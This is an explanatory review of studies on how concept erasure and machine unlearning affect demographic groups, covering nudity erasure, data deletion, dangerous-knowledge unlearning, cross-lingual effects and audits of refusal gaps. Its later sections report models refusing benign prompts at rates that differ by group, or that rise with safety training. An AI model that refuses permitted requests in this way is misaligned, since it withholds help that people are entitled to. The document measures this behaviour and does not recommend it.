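Erasing nudity sometimes removes the person altogether. After the UCE edit, the prompt "nudity" produced only landscapes or other unrelated images in Gong and colleagues' examples. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) counts an image with no recognisable person as a failure. Other tests don't make this distinction. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), five people labelled 2,000 images per method as nude or not nude, so an empty landscape and a clothed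 person would both count as successes.

The same difficulty arises in newer video generators. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) describes nudity as "deeply entangled with human structure" and therefore hard to suppress without making people look worse in general.

### Who appears by default

An erased model might also draw different people when the prompt doesn't specify anyone in particular. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, measured this for five erasure methods. They took ordinary prompts, such as one for a person walking down a street with an umbrella, and replaced "person" with "man" or "woman". They then used CLIP to compare the images:

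gender score = similarity of "person" images to "man" images − similarity of "person" images to "woman" images

A score above zero means the model's default person looks more like a man. The scores for ethnicity compare "White person" with "Black person" or "Asian person" in the same way. The evaluation used 15 sets of prompts for gender and 10 for ethnicity, with ten images per prompt.

Each figure is an average over seven erased unsafe concepts, including "sexual", "violence" and "hate", so none shows the effect of erasing nudity alone.

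| Model | Man over woman | White over Black | White over Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| with concept ablation | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| with ESD | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| with UCE | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| with MACE | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.009 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| with Forget-Me-Not | −0.002 | 0.034 | 0.037 |

All four methods tested on version 1.4 moved the default person slightly towards men. The results for ethnicity are mixed. Wei and colleagues write that ESD consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias, but their figures support this only for gender. For all five kinds of concept they erased, ESD scored lower than the original model for White over Black, and never higher for White over Asian.

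The gender result is fragile too. The changes are a few thousandths of a point, and the study gives no margins of error. When Wei and colleagues used SSIM, which compares the visual structure of images rather than their content, the original model's gender score was 0.051. ESD lowered it to 0.046 and UCE to 0.044.

Even if the shift is real, it may come from editing the weights, whatever concept the developer erases, rather than from removing sexual content in particular. Erasing everyday objects with ESD raised the gender score to 0.014, twice the figure for unsafe concepts. In one example, after ESD had erased "cat", the model's pictures of two people riding an elephant looked more like its pictures of two men.

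Forget-Me-Not was the only method that consistently reduced the scores, but this may not mean it made the model fairer. After it erased unsafe concepts, the requested object appeared in 77 percent of images, down from 95 percent. If a model follows its prompt less closely, its images for "person", "man" and "woman" become more alike, and the scores move towards zero.

These scores describe only the default output, not how well a model draws women on request.

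### Why nearby concepts are hard to separate

Wei and colleagues also tested whether models could still draw other things after an unsafe concept was erased. For each unsafe concept, they prompted the models for random objects and for safe concepts that look similar, such as "intimacy" for "sexual".

| Model | Unsafe concept absent when named | Random objects drawn | Safe look-alikes drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
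| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 47% | 95% | 63% |
| with concept ablation | 60% | 96% | 59% |
| with ESD | 81% | 92% | 48% |
| with UCE | 62% | 93% | 62% |
| with MACE | 81% | 95% | 57% |

ESD lowered the model's performance by 3 percentage points on random objects and by 15 on safe look-alikes of unsafe content. UCE barely lowered performance on the look-alikes, but it also removed much less of the unsafe content. If a group's ordinary pictures resemble nudity more than other groups' do, a method like ESD could degrade the model's depictions of that group more than those of others, even if its average performance hardly changed.

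The reason lies in how a model represents concepts, which is as embeddings that you can picture as arrows. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

In UCE's formula, the effect of this overlap can be calculated. Suppose a developer erases "nudity" and lists nothing to preserve. UCE changes the output for "nudity" by some amount, d. Among all the edits that do this, the one that changes the weights least will also change the output for any other prompt:

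change for the other prompt = d × cosine similarity to "nudity"

If the embeddings for "breastfeeding" and "nudity" had the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the edit would move "breastfeeding" 90 percent as far as "nudity", in the same direction. A prompt whose embedding was at right angles to that of "nudity" wouldn't move at all.

The developer could add "breastfeeding" to the list of concepts to preserve, which would cancel the unwanted change. But separating two such similar arrows would require changing the weights about 2.3 times as much, which could disturb the images produced by other prompts. The list also protects only the concepts the developer thought of.

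### Deleting "young woman" from a classifier

Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, studied this kind of overlap in CLIP, which they used as a classifier rather than to generate images. They gave it 19,962 photographs of celebrities and had it choose the best of four descriptions for each: young woman, young man, old woman or old man. They then tried to make it forget young women in three ways:

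- Prompt erasure deletes the description "young woman".
- Prompt reweighting deletes it and blends its embedding into the other three descriptions.
- Projection finds the direction from the average photograph of everyone else to the average photograph of a young woman, and removes that direction from every photograph and description.

The accuracy for each group can be worked out from the published averages and changes. These are the figures for one of the three versions of CLIP they tested:

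| Group | Before | Prompt erasure | Prompt reweighting | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 99% | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| Young men | 92% | 93% | 78% | 63% |
| Older women | 26% | 97% | 96% | 26% |
| Older men | 45% | 45% | 74% | 11% |

The 71-point rise for older women was a gain in accuracy, though Haruna and colleagues describe it as bias that moved from one group to another. Deleting a description can only change the labels of photographs that used to receive it, so the classifier must have been labelling about 71 percent of the older women as young. After the deletion, it labelled them correctly. It now mislabelled the young women, because the correct label for them no longer existed.

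The paper's two summary measures make the result look worse than it was. The "redistribution score" averages the size of the changes in the other three groups and ignores their direction, so a gain of 71 points counts the same as a loss of 71. The "parity gap" is the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracy, including that of the deleted group, which is bound to be zero. It rose from 73 to 97 points under prompt erasure, but among the other three groups it fell from 67 to 52.

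Projection did reduce accuracy, by 30 points for young men and 34 for older men, while older women's accuracy hardly changed. It therefore induced a gap that disadvantaged men. The losses were similar or larger in the other two versions of CLIP. A likely reason is that men made up 80 percent of the photographs outside the deleted group. The direction from the average of those photographs to the average young woman was therefore largely the direction from men to women, and removing it removed much of the information the classifier used to tell them apart.

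The model separated faces more by gender than by age, which helps explain why older women were so affected by the deleted label. The average photograph of a young woman had a cosine similarity of 0.945 to that of an older woman and 0.885 to that of a young man.

Haruna and colleagues argue that no linear method, such as projection, can forget young women completely, because young women's average similarity to everyone else was 0.929. The figure alone doesn't show this. All photographs of faces have a lot in common, so high similarities are expected, and their order is more informative than their size. Even with similarities this high, the original classifier labelled 92 percent of young men correctly.

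Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a CLIP model to process prompts, so erasing one group from it could affect similar groups. But a classifier has to assign one of the four labels, while a generator that can no longer draw a young woman might draw an older woman, a man or an empty street. The study can't show which of these is most likely.

### Bodies missing from the tests

None of these studies tested whether a generator could still draw breastfeeding, a medical examination, or the bodies of disabled, transgender or darker-skinned people after nudity was erased. Wei and colleagues came closest to testing skin color, with their prompts for Black and Asian people, but they measured which group the default person resembled rather than how well the model drew each group.

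Erasing nudity may make an image generator worse at depicting some people, because a picture of a nursing mother or a mastectomy scar can show the same part of the body that developers are trying to remove. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) warns that classifiers for sexual content may flag certain identities or bodies more than others. A biased classifier could make erasure look less successful for one group and lead a developer to apply more erasure.

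Default prompts would also reveal little about darker skin. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), a study of beauty standards in image generators, participants placed 86.5 percent of the images in the three lightest of six skin types.

Researchers could test this with existing models. They would ask the original model and the one with nudity erased for the same harmless pictures of people from each demographic group, starting from the same random noise, and have human raters judge whether the person appears and the body looks right.

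They would also need to test newer generators. *VisualErase*, from October 2026, still uses the four-year-old Stable Diffusion 1.4. It teaches the model to remove nudity using 109 pairs of images in which the clothed version keeps the same person, pose and scene. This could teach a generator to change the clothing without changing the person, but with so few examples, the result may depend on whose bodies they show.

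## Does deleting people's data from a model hurt the groups they belong to?

When a company deletes data mostly from people in one group, the model can become less accurate for that group or change what it infers about the group's other members. In one experiment, researchers deleted half the photographs of Black people in their twenties from an image classifier's training data and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on that group fell by 12.5 percentage points, while its overall accuracy fell by less than one point.

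Most of this research concerns privacy. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask companies to delete their personal data, and unlearning is one way to comply. Developers use many of the same algorithms to remove harmful content. SalUn, for example, is a standard method for deleting photographs from classifiers and is also used to erase nudity from image generators. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used closely related training objectives to remove both invented private facts and national stereotypes from a language model. Side effects caused by the algorithm could therefore appear in both kinds of work, but those that depend on who asks for deletion may not appear when developers remove harmful content.

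### The forget-retain objective

Most unlearning methods for language models train the finished model further on a forget set and a retain set. A common method, gradient difference, minimises:

loss = −a × (average error on the forget set) + b × (average error on the retain set)

The minus sign makes training raise the error on the forget set, while the other term keeps the error on the retain set low. The numbers a and b set the balance between the two. Gradient ascent leaves out the retain set and often damages the whole model, since nothing limits how far the error can rise. NPO (negative preference optimisation) is gentler because its updates shrink as the model becomes less likely to give the unwanted answer.

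The retain term is an average, so like the average loss in ordinary training, it gives a small group little protection.

Researchers usually judge an unlearned model by comparing it with one retrained from scratch without the deleted data, called the forget set. The retrained model may still classify a deleted person's photograph correctly, because it has learned from similar photographs of other people. A good unlearning method should therefore match the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set, which may be well above zero. Developers want approximate methods because retraining for every deletion request is too expensive. This comparison tests only deletion, and a retrained model can be less fair than the original.

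### When one group leaves

Suppose a model learns from 100 younger and 100 older people, and half of each group is rich. Then half of the rich older people have their data deleted.

| | Rich | Not rich | Share who are rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Older people, before | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Older people, after | 25 | 50 | 33% |

Even though the deletion worked perfectly, a model that learns accurately from the remaining data will predict that older people are less likely to be rich, a bias it didn't have before.

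Real deletion requests are uneven too. In *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) cite two studies of such requests. In one, 44.4 percent of requests concerning news websites were about professional wrongdoing or crime. The other found that wealthier and better-educated people are more likely to ask for deletion. Dixon and colleagues found that toxic comments mention some groups unusually often, so a developer who removes toxic text can create a similar imbalance without any requests.

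De Min and colleagues tested what happens when all the deleted images come from one group. Their classifier predicted people's ages from face photographs in the FairFace dataset. They deleted half of the training photographs of Black people aged 20 to 29 and compared several ways of updating the model. One method, SCRUB, pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's on the deleted photographs and keeps them close on the rest.

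| Model | Accuracy on Black people aged 20–29 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2% | 57.2% |
| Retrained | 58.7% | 56.5% |
| Retrained with reweighting | 69.6% | 56.7% |
| SalUn | 60.3% | 55.9% |
| SCRUB | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| SCRUB with reweighting | 70.2% | 57.2% |
| MIU | 66.1% | 57.2% |
| MIU with reweighting | 70.3% | 57.1% |

Reweighting makes the group's remaining photographs count for more in training, much like OpenAI's correction for DALL·E 2. OpenAI had to estimate which kinds of image were missing, but here the researchers knew each person's group.

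MIU is De Min and colleagues' own method. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much the model's internal features reveal about a person's group and the correct answer. MIU reduces this for the deleted photographs and keeps it near its original level for the rest. Without reweighting, MIU preserved the group's accuracy better than SalUn or SCRUB, but SCRUB did just as well once reweighting was added, so the simpler correction accounted for most of the benefit on this dataset. MIU without reweighting still classified 74.7 percent of the deleted photographs correctly, compared with 57.8 percent for the ordinary retrained model. De Min and colleagues attribute this to the part of the method that protects the group's accuracy, rather than to a failure to forget.

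The effect of deletion also depends on the size of the group. In a collection of celebrity photographs, deletion reduced blond men from 0.8 to 0.1 percent of the training images, and accuracy on them fell by about 20 percent. It reduced women who weren't blonde from 44 to 7 percent, but accuracy on them barely changed.

The classifier may not have become worse at analysing Black faces overall. The researchers defined the group by both race and age, and age is what the classifier predicts, so the deletion left fewer Black people in their twenties in the training data but just as many of other ages. The retrained model may only have become less likely to predict "20 to 29" for a Black person. If so, its accuracy on Black people of other ages could have risen.

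### Fairness in the original training

Another approach is to train the model to be fair from the start and make sure that deletion doesn't undo this. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, did this for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model than a neural network. They added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = (average difference in score between members of group A and members of group B who have the same correct answer)²

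The fairness penalty makes deletion harder. Many fast unlearning methods assume that each person adds a separate amount to the loss, which the method can subtract. The penalty instead compares each person's score with the score of everyone in the other group who has the same correct answer, so removing one person changes many terms. Oesterling and colleagues' method recalculates the affected pairs, then updates the model in a single step using the slope and curvature of the loss. It was 2 to 20 times as fast as retraining. They also proved a limit on how much less fair the updated model can be than a retrained one, and this limit shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

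They tested the method on data about criminal defendants, incomes and high-school students, and measured unfairness by how much true and false positive rates differed between two racial groups. Whether they deleted people at random, from the majority or from the minority, the method's results stayed close to those of a model retrained with the same penalty. It was usually much fairer than unlearning methods without the penalty, but most of that advantage probably comes from the original training, and the unlearning step only had to preserve it.

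Deleting data from a minority doesn't always increase unfairness. On the income data, the ordinary methods became fairer as more of the minority's data was deleted, perhaps because some of the deleted records were unusual cases. The minority made up only about 10 percent of that dataset, so the largest deletion removed nearly all of the minority's data, and the results for models trained with the penalty became very unstable.

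### Four thousand invented people

Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, studied the same problem in language models that can also read images. They built FAIRGET, a benchmark of about 225,000 questions and answers about 4,000 invented people, so no model could already know anything about them. They generated more than 450,000 faces, used a classifier to estimate each person's age, gender and ethnicity, and chose 4,000 faces that represented every combination equally. They made ten pictures of each person and wrote profiles that included a name, home, job, salary, height, relationship status and political leaning.

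The researchers trained two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Idefics3-8B, on half of the people. They then deleted half of the data for one group, such as right-wing men, and asked the model about people it had never seen. They measured unfairness by the demographic parity gap. For right-wing men, this is:

gap = | share of men the model calls right-wing − share of women the model calls right-wing |

The researchers had assigned adults' political views at random, so a fair model's gap should be close to zero. The table compares the original model with a retrained one and with two unlearning methods. SimNPO is a recent version of NPO that adjusts for answer length, and FAUN is the researchers' own method. All figures are gaps in percentage points.

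| Model and deleted group | Original | Retrained | SimNPO | FAUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, right-wing men | 4.25 | 30.42 | 6.61 | 0.18 |
| Qwen, adults with low net worth | 4.35 | 17.65 | 7.30 | 7.10 |
| Qwen, single Asian people | 4.64 | 6.36 | 4.54 | 5.38 |
| Qwen, tall women | 6.99 | 14.89 | 7.01 | 3.33 |
| Idefics3, right-wing men | 7.08 | 22.00 | 25.19 | 1.02 |
| Idefics3, adults with low net worth | 0.78 | 12.99 | 4.90 | 6.35 |
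| Idefics3, single Asian people | 9.08 | 8.18 | 9.83 | 5.72 |
| Idefics3, tall women | 1.43 | 22.46 | 0.29 | 10.57 |

(Elsewhere, the paper swaps the original and retrained figures for right-wing men with those for adults with low net worth. The gap rises either way.)

Retraining widened the gap in seven of the eight cases. Retraining Qwen without half of the data about tall women, for example, raised the gap from 6.99 to 14.89 points. Retraining uses no unlearning algorithm, so much of this unfairness probably comes from the deletion itself, as in the example of rich older people. An approximate method that perfectly reproduced the retrained model would have the same bias. Smaller differences may be due to chance, since the original models had gaps of up to 9 points despite the balanced data.

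For each person in the forget set, FAUN calculates how the model's average activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a question, differ from those for everyone in the retain set. It then trains the model on questions about people in the retain set while adding this difference to the activations. The model learns to give other people's answers when its activations resemble those for the deleted person. After enough of this training, questions about the deleted person tend to produce wrong answers.

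But if most of the deleted people are right-wing men, the difference also contains information about right-wing men in general. FAUN therefore finds the main directions in which activations vary and discards those strongest in the forget set's average. It assumes that these describe the group, because the deleted people have that in common, and that the remaining directions distinguish individuals. Unlike MIU, it can be used without knowing which group anyone belongs to.

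When the researchers deleted right-wing men's data from Qwen, this correction reduced FAUN's gap from 23.32 points to 0.16 and hardly changed accuracy on the retain set.

The paper's summary reports a gap of 6.35 points for FAUN and 25.19 for SimNPO, but these figures come from different deletions on Idefics3. Deleting right-wing men's data left a gap of 1.02 points with FAUN and 25.19 with SimNPO. Deleting the data of adults with low net worth left a gap of 6.35 with FAUN and 4.90 with SimNPO. FAUN had the smaller gap in five of the eight cases and averaged 5.0 points, compared with 8.2 for SimNPO. Almost all of that advantage comes from SimNPO's 25.19, and without that case the averages are 5.5 and 5.8.

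FAUN also erased less knowledge than retraining. After FAUN deleted right-wing men from Qwen, the model still answered about 35 percent of the questions about them correctly, compared with about 17 percent after retraining. FAUN reduced accuracy on everyone else from 67 to 58 percent, while retraining left it about the same. FAUN also lowered the model's scores on a general test of image understanding, which the researchers attribute to a retain set that contained only their invented people.

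A small demographic parity gap doesn't mean that a model has kept its abilities, since a model that always answers "I don't know" treats all groups equally. When the researchers trained Qwen to give that answer about adults with low net worth, the gap almost disappeared (0.04 points), but accuracy on the retain set fell to 17 percent. FAIRGET reports retain-set accuracy only as an average, so it shows how deletion changes a model's assumptions about a group, but not whether the model became less useful for that group.

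### Rare data is harder to delete

Unlearning can also fail a group by removing too little. Models tend to memorise rare examples more strongly than common ones, so these may be harder to remove. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, tested this with emails from the energy company Enron. They replaced the area codes of phone numbers with the rarest one in the data and left the rest of each email unchanged. Then they trained language models on the emails, applied six unlearning methods and tried to detect whether each deleted email had been in the training data. They calculated:

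leakage = (attack's success on the unlearned model − its success on the retrained model) / its success on the retrained model

In most cases, leakage was at least 20 percent higher for emails with rare details. With GPT-2 and SCRUB, for example, leakage under one attack was 0.167 for randomly chosen emails and 0.251 for the same emails with the rare area code. Most of that difference existed before unlearning, when the figures were 0.190 and 0.283, and SCRUB removed little from either set.

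In the paper's title, "minority" means any rare value, such as an area code, an email domain or the year of a court judgment. People from a small ethnic group might face the same risk if their names or other details are rare in the training data, but the study didn't test this. A developer who tests unlearning only on randomly chosen people would probably miss the risk.

### Dangerous knowledge in language models

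Developers also use unlearning to remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer system. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) tests this with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. After unlearning, a model should do badly on these questions but keep its other knowledge. Researchers often check that other knowledge with MMLU, a test of about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects. *ICCU* (2026), for instance, combines all 57 subjects to look for unintended damage, so it can't show whether the damage falls more heavily on knowledge that matters to a particular group.

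No published audit seems to have tested whether unlearning dangerous knowledge reduces a model's ability more for some dialects or identities than for others. However, research on where the damage from unlearning spreads gives some idea of what such an audit might find.

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, grouped Wikipedia passages into ten topics and made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They used three methods to unlearn each set separately from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.4 times on other topics. Every model and method showed the most damage on the forget set and the least on other topics, but the damage was much smaller with NPO and the third method, which raised perplexity on the forget set to only 1.05 to 1.65 times its original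 value.

Perplexity is an imperfect measure of lost ability, so Su and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions about the passages to test the Llama models trained with gradient ascent. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. The losses followed the same order as with perplexity, but closeness to the forget set made much less difference to accuracy.

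They then tried to predict the damage before unlearning. They converted each passage into an embedding and compared the average embedding of the forget set with that of the test passages. The distance between the two averages was the strongest single predictor, and greater distances meant less damage. Similarity in vocabulary and passage length also helped predict the damage.

If the same pattern holds for text about people, unlearning should damage a model's performance on harmless text about a group more when the forget set contains a lot of text about that group. A developer who unlearns hateful posts about Muslims might damage the model's knowledge of Ramadan more than its knowledge of Easter. Unlearning dangerous facts about viruses might damage harmless knowledge about Ebola, which matters more to people in some countries than in others. A forget set with many posts in African American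 English could damage the model's ability in that dialect. These are predictions, since Su and colleagues did not test groups or dialects.

Unlearning stereotypes can also make a model less helpful on unrelated questions. Farashah and colleagues trained a model to answer "Unknown" to questions that invited a stereotype about a nationality. The model tended to give neutral answers to unrelated questions too, unless training included an extra term that kept its other answers close to the original model's. The researchers didn't report whether this happened more often with questions about some nationalities than others.

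### Differences between languages

The closest evidence on unequal damage comes from comparing languages. In another experiment, Farashah and colleagues trained Aya-Expanse 8B on facts about invented authors in ten languages, then made it unlearn the facts about two of them, using one language at a time. Forgetting stayed mostly within that language, and it spread more between languages with similar sentence structure. Unlearning in English raised perplexity on ordinary web text by an average of 0.55 across the ten languages, with the largest rise, 0.71, in Indonesian. Unlearning in Farsi raised it by an average of 1.44, and by 2.57 in Farsi itself.

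Unlearning in English would therefore not necessarily harm English speakers the most. But these increases are absolute, so we can't tell which language had the largest relative increase without the starting values.

General tests can miss this kind of damage in any language. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) matched each fact they deleted with a similar one that the model should keep. A model made to forget Hurricane Helene, for example, should still know about Hurricane Milton. They tested six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B in ten languages and found that a model could lose much of this related knowledge and still score almost as well as before on a general multilingual test. When they tried to make the model forget something in only one language, the forgetting spread to others.

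Harmful content unlearned in one language can survive in others. In *Learn and Unlearn* (2024), unlearning false information in English removed about 90 percent of harmful answers to English prompts but did not carry over well to other languages. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that forgetting spread more between languages that share a script or family, and that it also depended on how much text in each language the model was originally trained on. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found similarly uneven results in three model families. A developer who unlearns harmful material only in English could therefore leave speakers of other languages less protected, even if the model's useful abilities in those languages are undamaged.

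## How much of a measured disparity is real?

A chat model can refuse prompts about one group more often than prompts about another simply because more of the test prompts about that group are toxic. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of toxic prompts and 5 percent of benign ones, whichever group they mention. If 10 percent of the test prompts about the first group are toxic and 50 percent of those about the second are, the model will refuse 13.5 percent of the prompts about the first group and 47.5 percent of those about the second.

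### The mix of prompts

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, the audit of 21 open models, corrects for this by calculating what each group's refusal rate would be if every group had the same mix of prompts:

adjusted rate = (refusal rate on the group's toxic prompts × toxic share of the whole test) + (refusal rate on the group's benign prompts × benign share of the whole test)

If 30 percent of the whole test is toxic, the gap in the example disappears:

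| | Toxic prompts about the group | Observed refusal rate | Adjusted refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 13.5% | 30.5% |
| Group B | 50% | 47.5% | 30.5% |

In the audit itself, the correction was small, changing a group's refusal rate by at most 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model.

A refusal rate adjusted for toxicity still combines refusals of toxic prompts, which are usually right, with refusals of benign ones, which are usually wrong. A model could refuse more of the benign prompts about one group but fewer of the toxic ones, and the two differences could cancel out. Auditors who want to measure how much useful help a model withholds should therefore report the refusal rate for benign prompts separately. Even then, the benign prompts may cover different topics, such as cooking for one group and discrimination for another, and adjusting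 for toxicity won't correct for that difference.

### The same sentence about seven groups

A stricter test keeps the sentence and changes only the group. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, did this with HateCheck, a public set of 3,728 short texts with labels that say whether each is hateful. It includes 421 templates with identical wording for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. In September 2026, Wang and Song had four language models from Chinese developers classify every text and give a short reason. They then calculated:

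excess error = error rate for one group − average error rate for the other six groups on the same templates

All four models looked accurate overall. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful texts, was above 95 percent.

On HateCheck, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the non-hateful statements about Black people and no more than 3.6 percent of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On the templates shared across groups, the model's excess error for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points.

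Wang and Song conclude that differences in false positives "largely vanish" once the wording is the same. That conclusion is too strong for this model. The remaining difference of 3.6 points should be compared with the original difference, which was at least 6.8 points, rather than with the 10.4 percent error rate. As much as half of the original difference may therefore have survived. The 95 percent interval for the remaining difference, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.2 to 7.8 points. But there were 28 such intervals, one for each combination of model and group, and one or two would probably exclude zero by chance even if no model were biased.

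The evidence that some groups get less protection from abuse is much stronger. Three of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups.

| Model | Excess misses for women, in points | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 | 5.4 to 11.2 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 | 2.3 to 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 | 0.4 to 3.1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.5 |

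Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Its reasons differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates on which it missed hatred of women. (A model's stated reason may not be what caused its answer.)

Swapping a word can change what a sentence means, and "women like you" may be a more common way to insult one person than "trans people like you". That can't be the whole explanation, because Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

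Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4's excess for women fell only to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. Its excess for immigrants, whom the definition doesn't list, rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

### Do reclaimed slurs count?

GLM's eight errors on reclaimed slurs are an artefact if the auditor is testing whether the model reacts to the mention of Black people, because the sentences about other groups contained different words. But if the auditor wants to know whose harmless speech a filter blocks, the errors are part of the harm. A test that uses the same sentences for every group misses this harm, because only groups that have reclaimed slurs can have harmless posts blocked for using them.

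The uncorrected 10.4 percent doesn't measure that harm either, because the share of reclaimed slurs in HateCheck was a design choice and may be far from the share in real posts. A better estimate would weight each type of sentence by how often people write it.

It is also hard to establish which uses of slurs are harmless. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had 21 people label posts containing slurs that their own communities had reclaimed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.21 for a slur against women, 0.15 for one against gay people and 0.06 for one against Black people.

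Chance and Chang used labels from the same collection to test moderation systems, and the systems' performance on the three slurs followed the same order as annotator agreement. Their poor results on language reclaimed in Black communities may therefore partly reflect labels on which the annotators barely agreed. Poor labels don't explain the results of WildGuard, a guard model that flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs and nearly every hateful use, and so hardly distinguished between them.

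### Gaps without a baseline

Most audits of refusals test only the finished model. *VISTA* (2026), for example, reports how often six models that accept images refused questions about people of different races. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7 percent of questions about Asian people and 49.1 percent of those about Middle Eastern people. Without results from earlier versions of the models, these figures can't show how much of the gap comes from removing harmful content. *VISTA* also counted blank replies as refusals, and these may have been technical failures.

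Researchers often can't find a suitable earlier model. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) focuses on models its own researchers trained, because developers of the official chat versions don't disclose their safety data or training methods.

When developers publish earlier versions of a model, the measured effect depends on which one the auditor uses as the baseline. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked models survey questions about values in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and tracked one open model, OLMo-32B, through its training. It refused 9.3 percent of the sensitive questions after training on example conversations, 18.6 percent after preference training and 35.7 percent after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The final version's refusal rate is 26 percentage points higher than the first's and 17 points higher than the second's. None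 of these stages aimed only at removing harm, so neither figure isolates the effect of removing it.

The format of the prompts can also distort a comparison. Chat models receive each message inside a template that marks who is speaking, and a base model has usually never seen that template. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) found that this mismatch inflated one measure of safety training's effect on three models' internal activity by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. The study didn't measure refusals, but the same flaw could affect comparisons of refusals, such as the earlier one between Llama 1 and Llama 2, which used different prompt formats.

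Calculating the induced gap, which is one group's change minus the other's, removes part of this problem. If the template raises refusals by three points for both groups, those points cancel. They don't cancel if the template affects the groups differently, so using the same format for both models is safer.

### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a model refuses 4 percent of 400 harmless prompts about group A and 8 percent of 400 about group B. The usual 95 percent interval for the difference is:

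(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and n is the number of prompts per group. The difference is 4 points, with an interval from about 0.7 to 7.3, so the true gap could be negligible or nearly twice as large as measured. With 100 prompts per group, the interval would run from −2.6 to 10.6, and the auditor couldn't be confident about which group the model refuses more often.

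An induced gap is harder to estimate because it depends on four rates. If the model refused 2 percent of the prompts about each group before safety training, the induced gap is also 4 points. With four separate samples of 400 prompts each, its interval would run from 0.2 to 7.8 points. Using the same prompts before and after training usually narrows the interval, because an unusually easy or hard prompt affects both results.

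Many audits have fewer independent prompts than they seem to. Inserting 50 names into 8 template sentences makes 400 prompts, but one odd template will affect 50 of them. Wang and Song allowed for this by resampling whole templates 2,000 times, recalculating the excess error each time, and using the spread of the results as the uncertainty interval.

A small test measures refusal rates less precisely, and dividing its prompts by group makes each estimate less precise still. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports a margin of error for Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmless prompts of 0.22 points on OR-Bench and 2.49 points on the much smaller XSTest. An auditor who compares many groups and reports only the largest gap will also tend to overstate it. Repeating the test for those groups with new prompts would show how much of the gap was due to chance.

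### Names, dialects and faces as substitutes for people

Few audits test a system with people from the groups they draw conclusions about. Most use a proxy for group membership, such as a first name, and different proxies can give opposite results.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four demographic cues using 14.8 million prompts. The prompts asked for advice on health, salaries or the law, and the right answer never depended on race or gender. Three of the cues signalled that a user was Black or white through a first name, a stated identity or earlier conversations by real users. For the fourth, the researchers translated the prompts into African American English (AAE) and compared these with the untranslated versions.

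Testing three models on three kinds of advice gave nine combinations. In eight of them, at least two signals of race indicated bias in opposite directions, with 95 percent intervals that didn't overlap. An audit that used only one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of racial bias 32.4 percent of the time. The majority isn't necessarily right, since a model may really treat Black-sounding names and African American English differently. But a claim about "Black users" that rests on one signal is still unreliable.

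One reason is that models often don't connect a signal with the group it is meant to indicate. The researchers asked the models to guess each user's race and counted how often the models identified users with a Black signal as Black.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| AAE | 14.5% | 9.7% |
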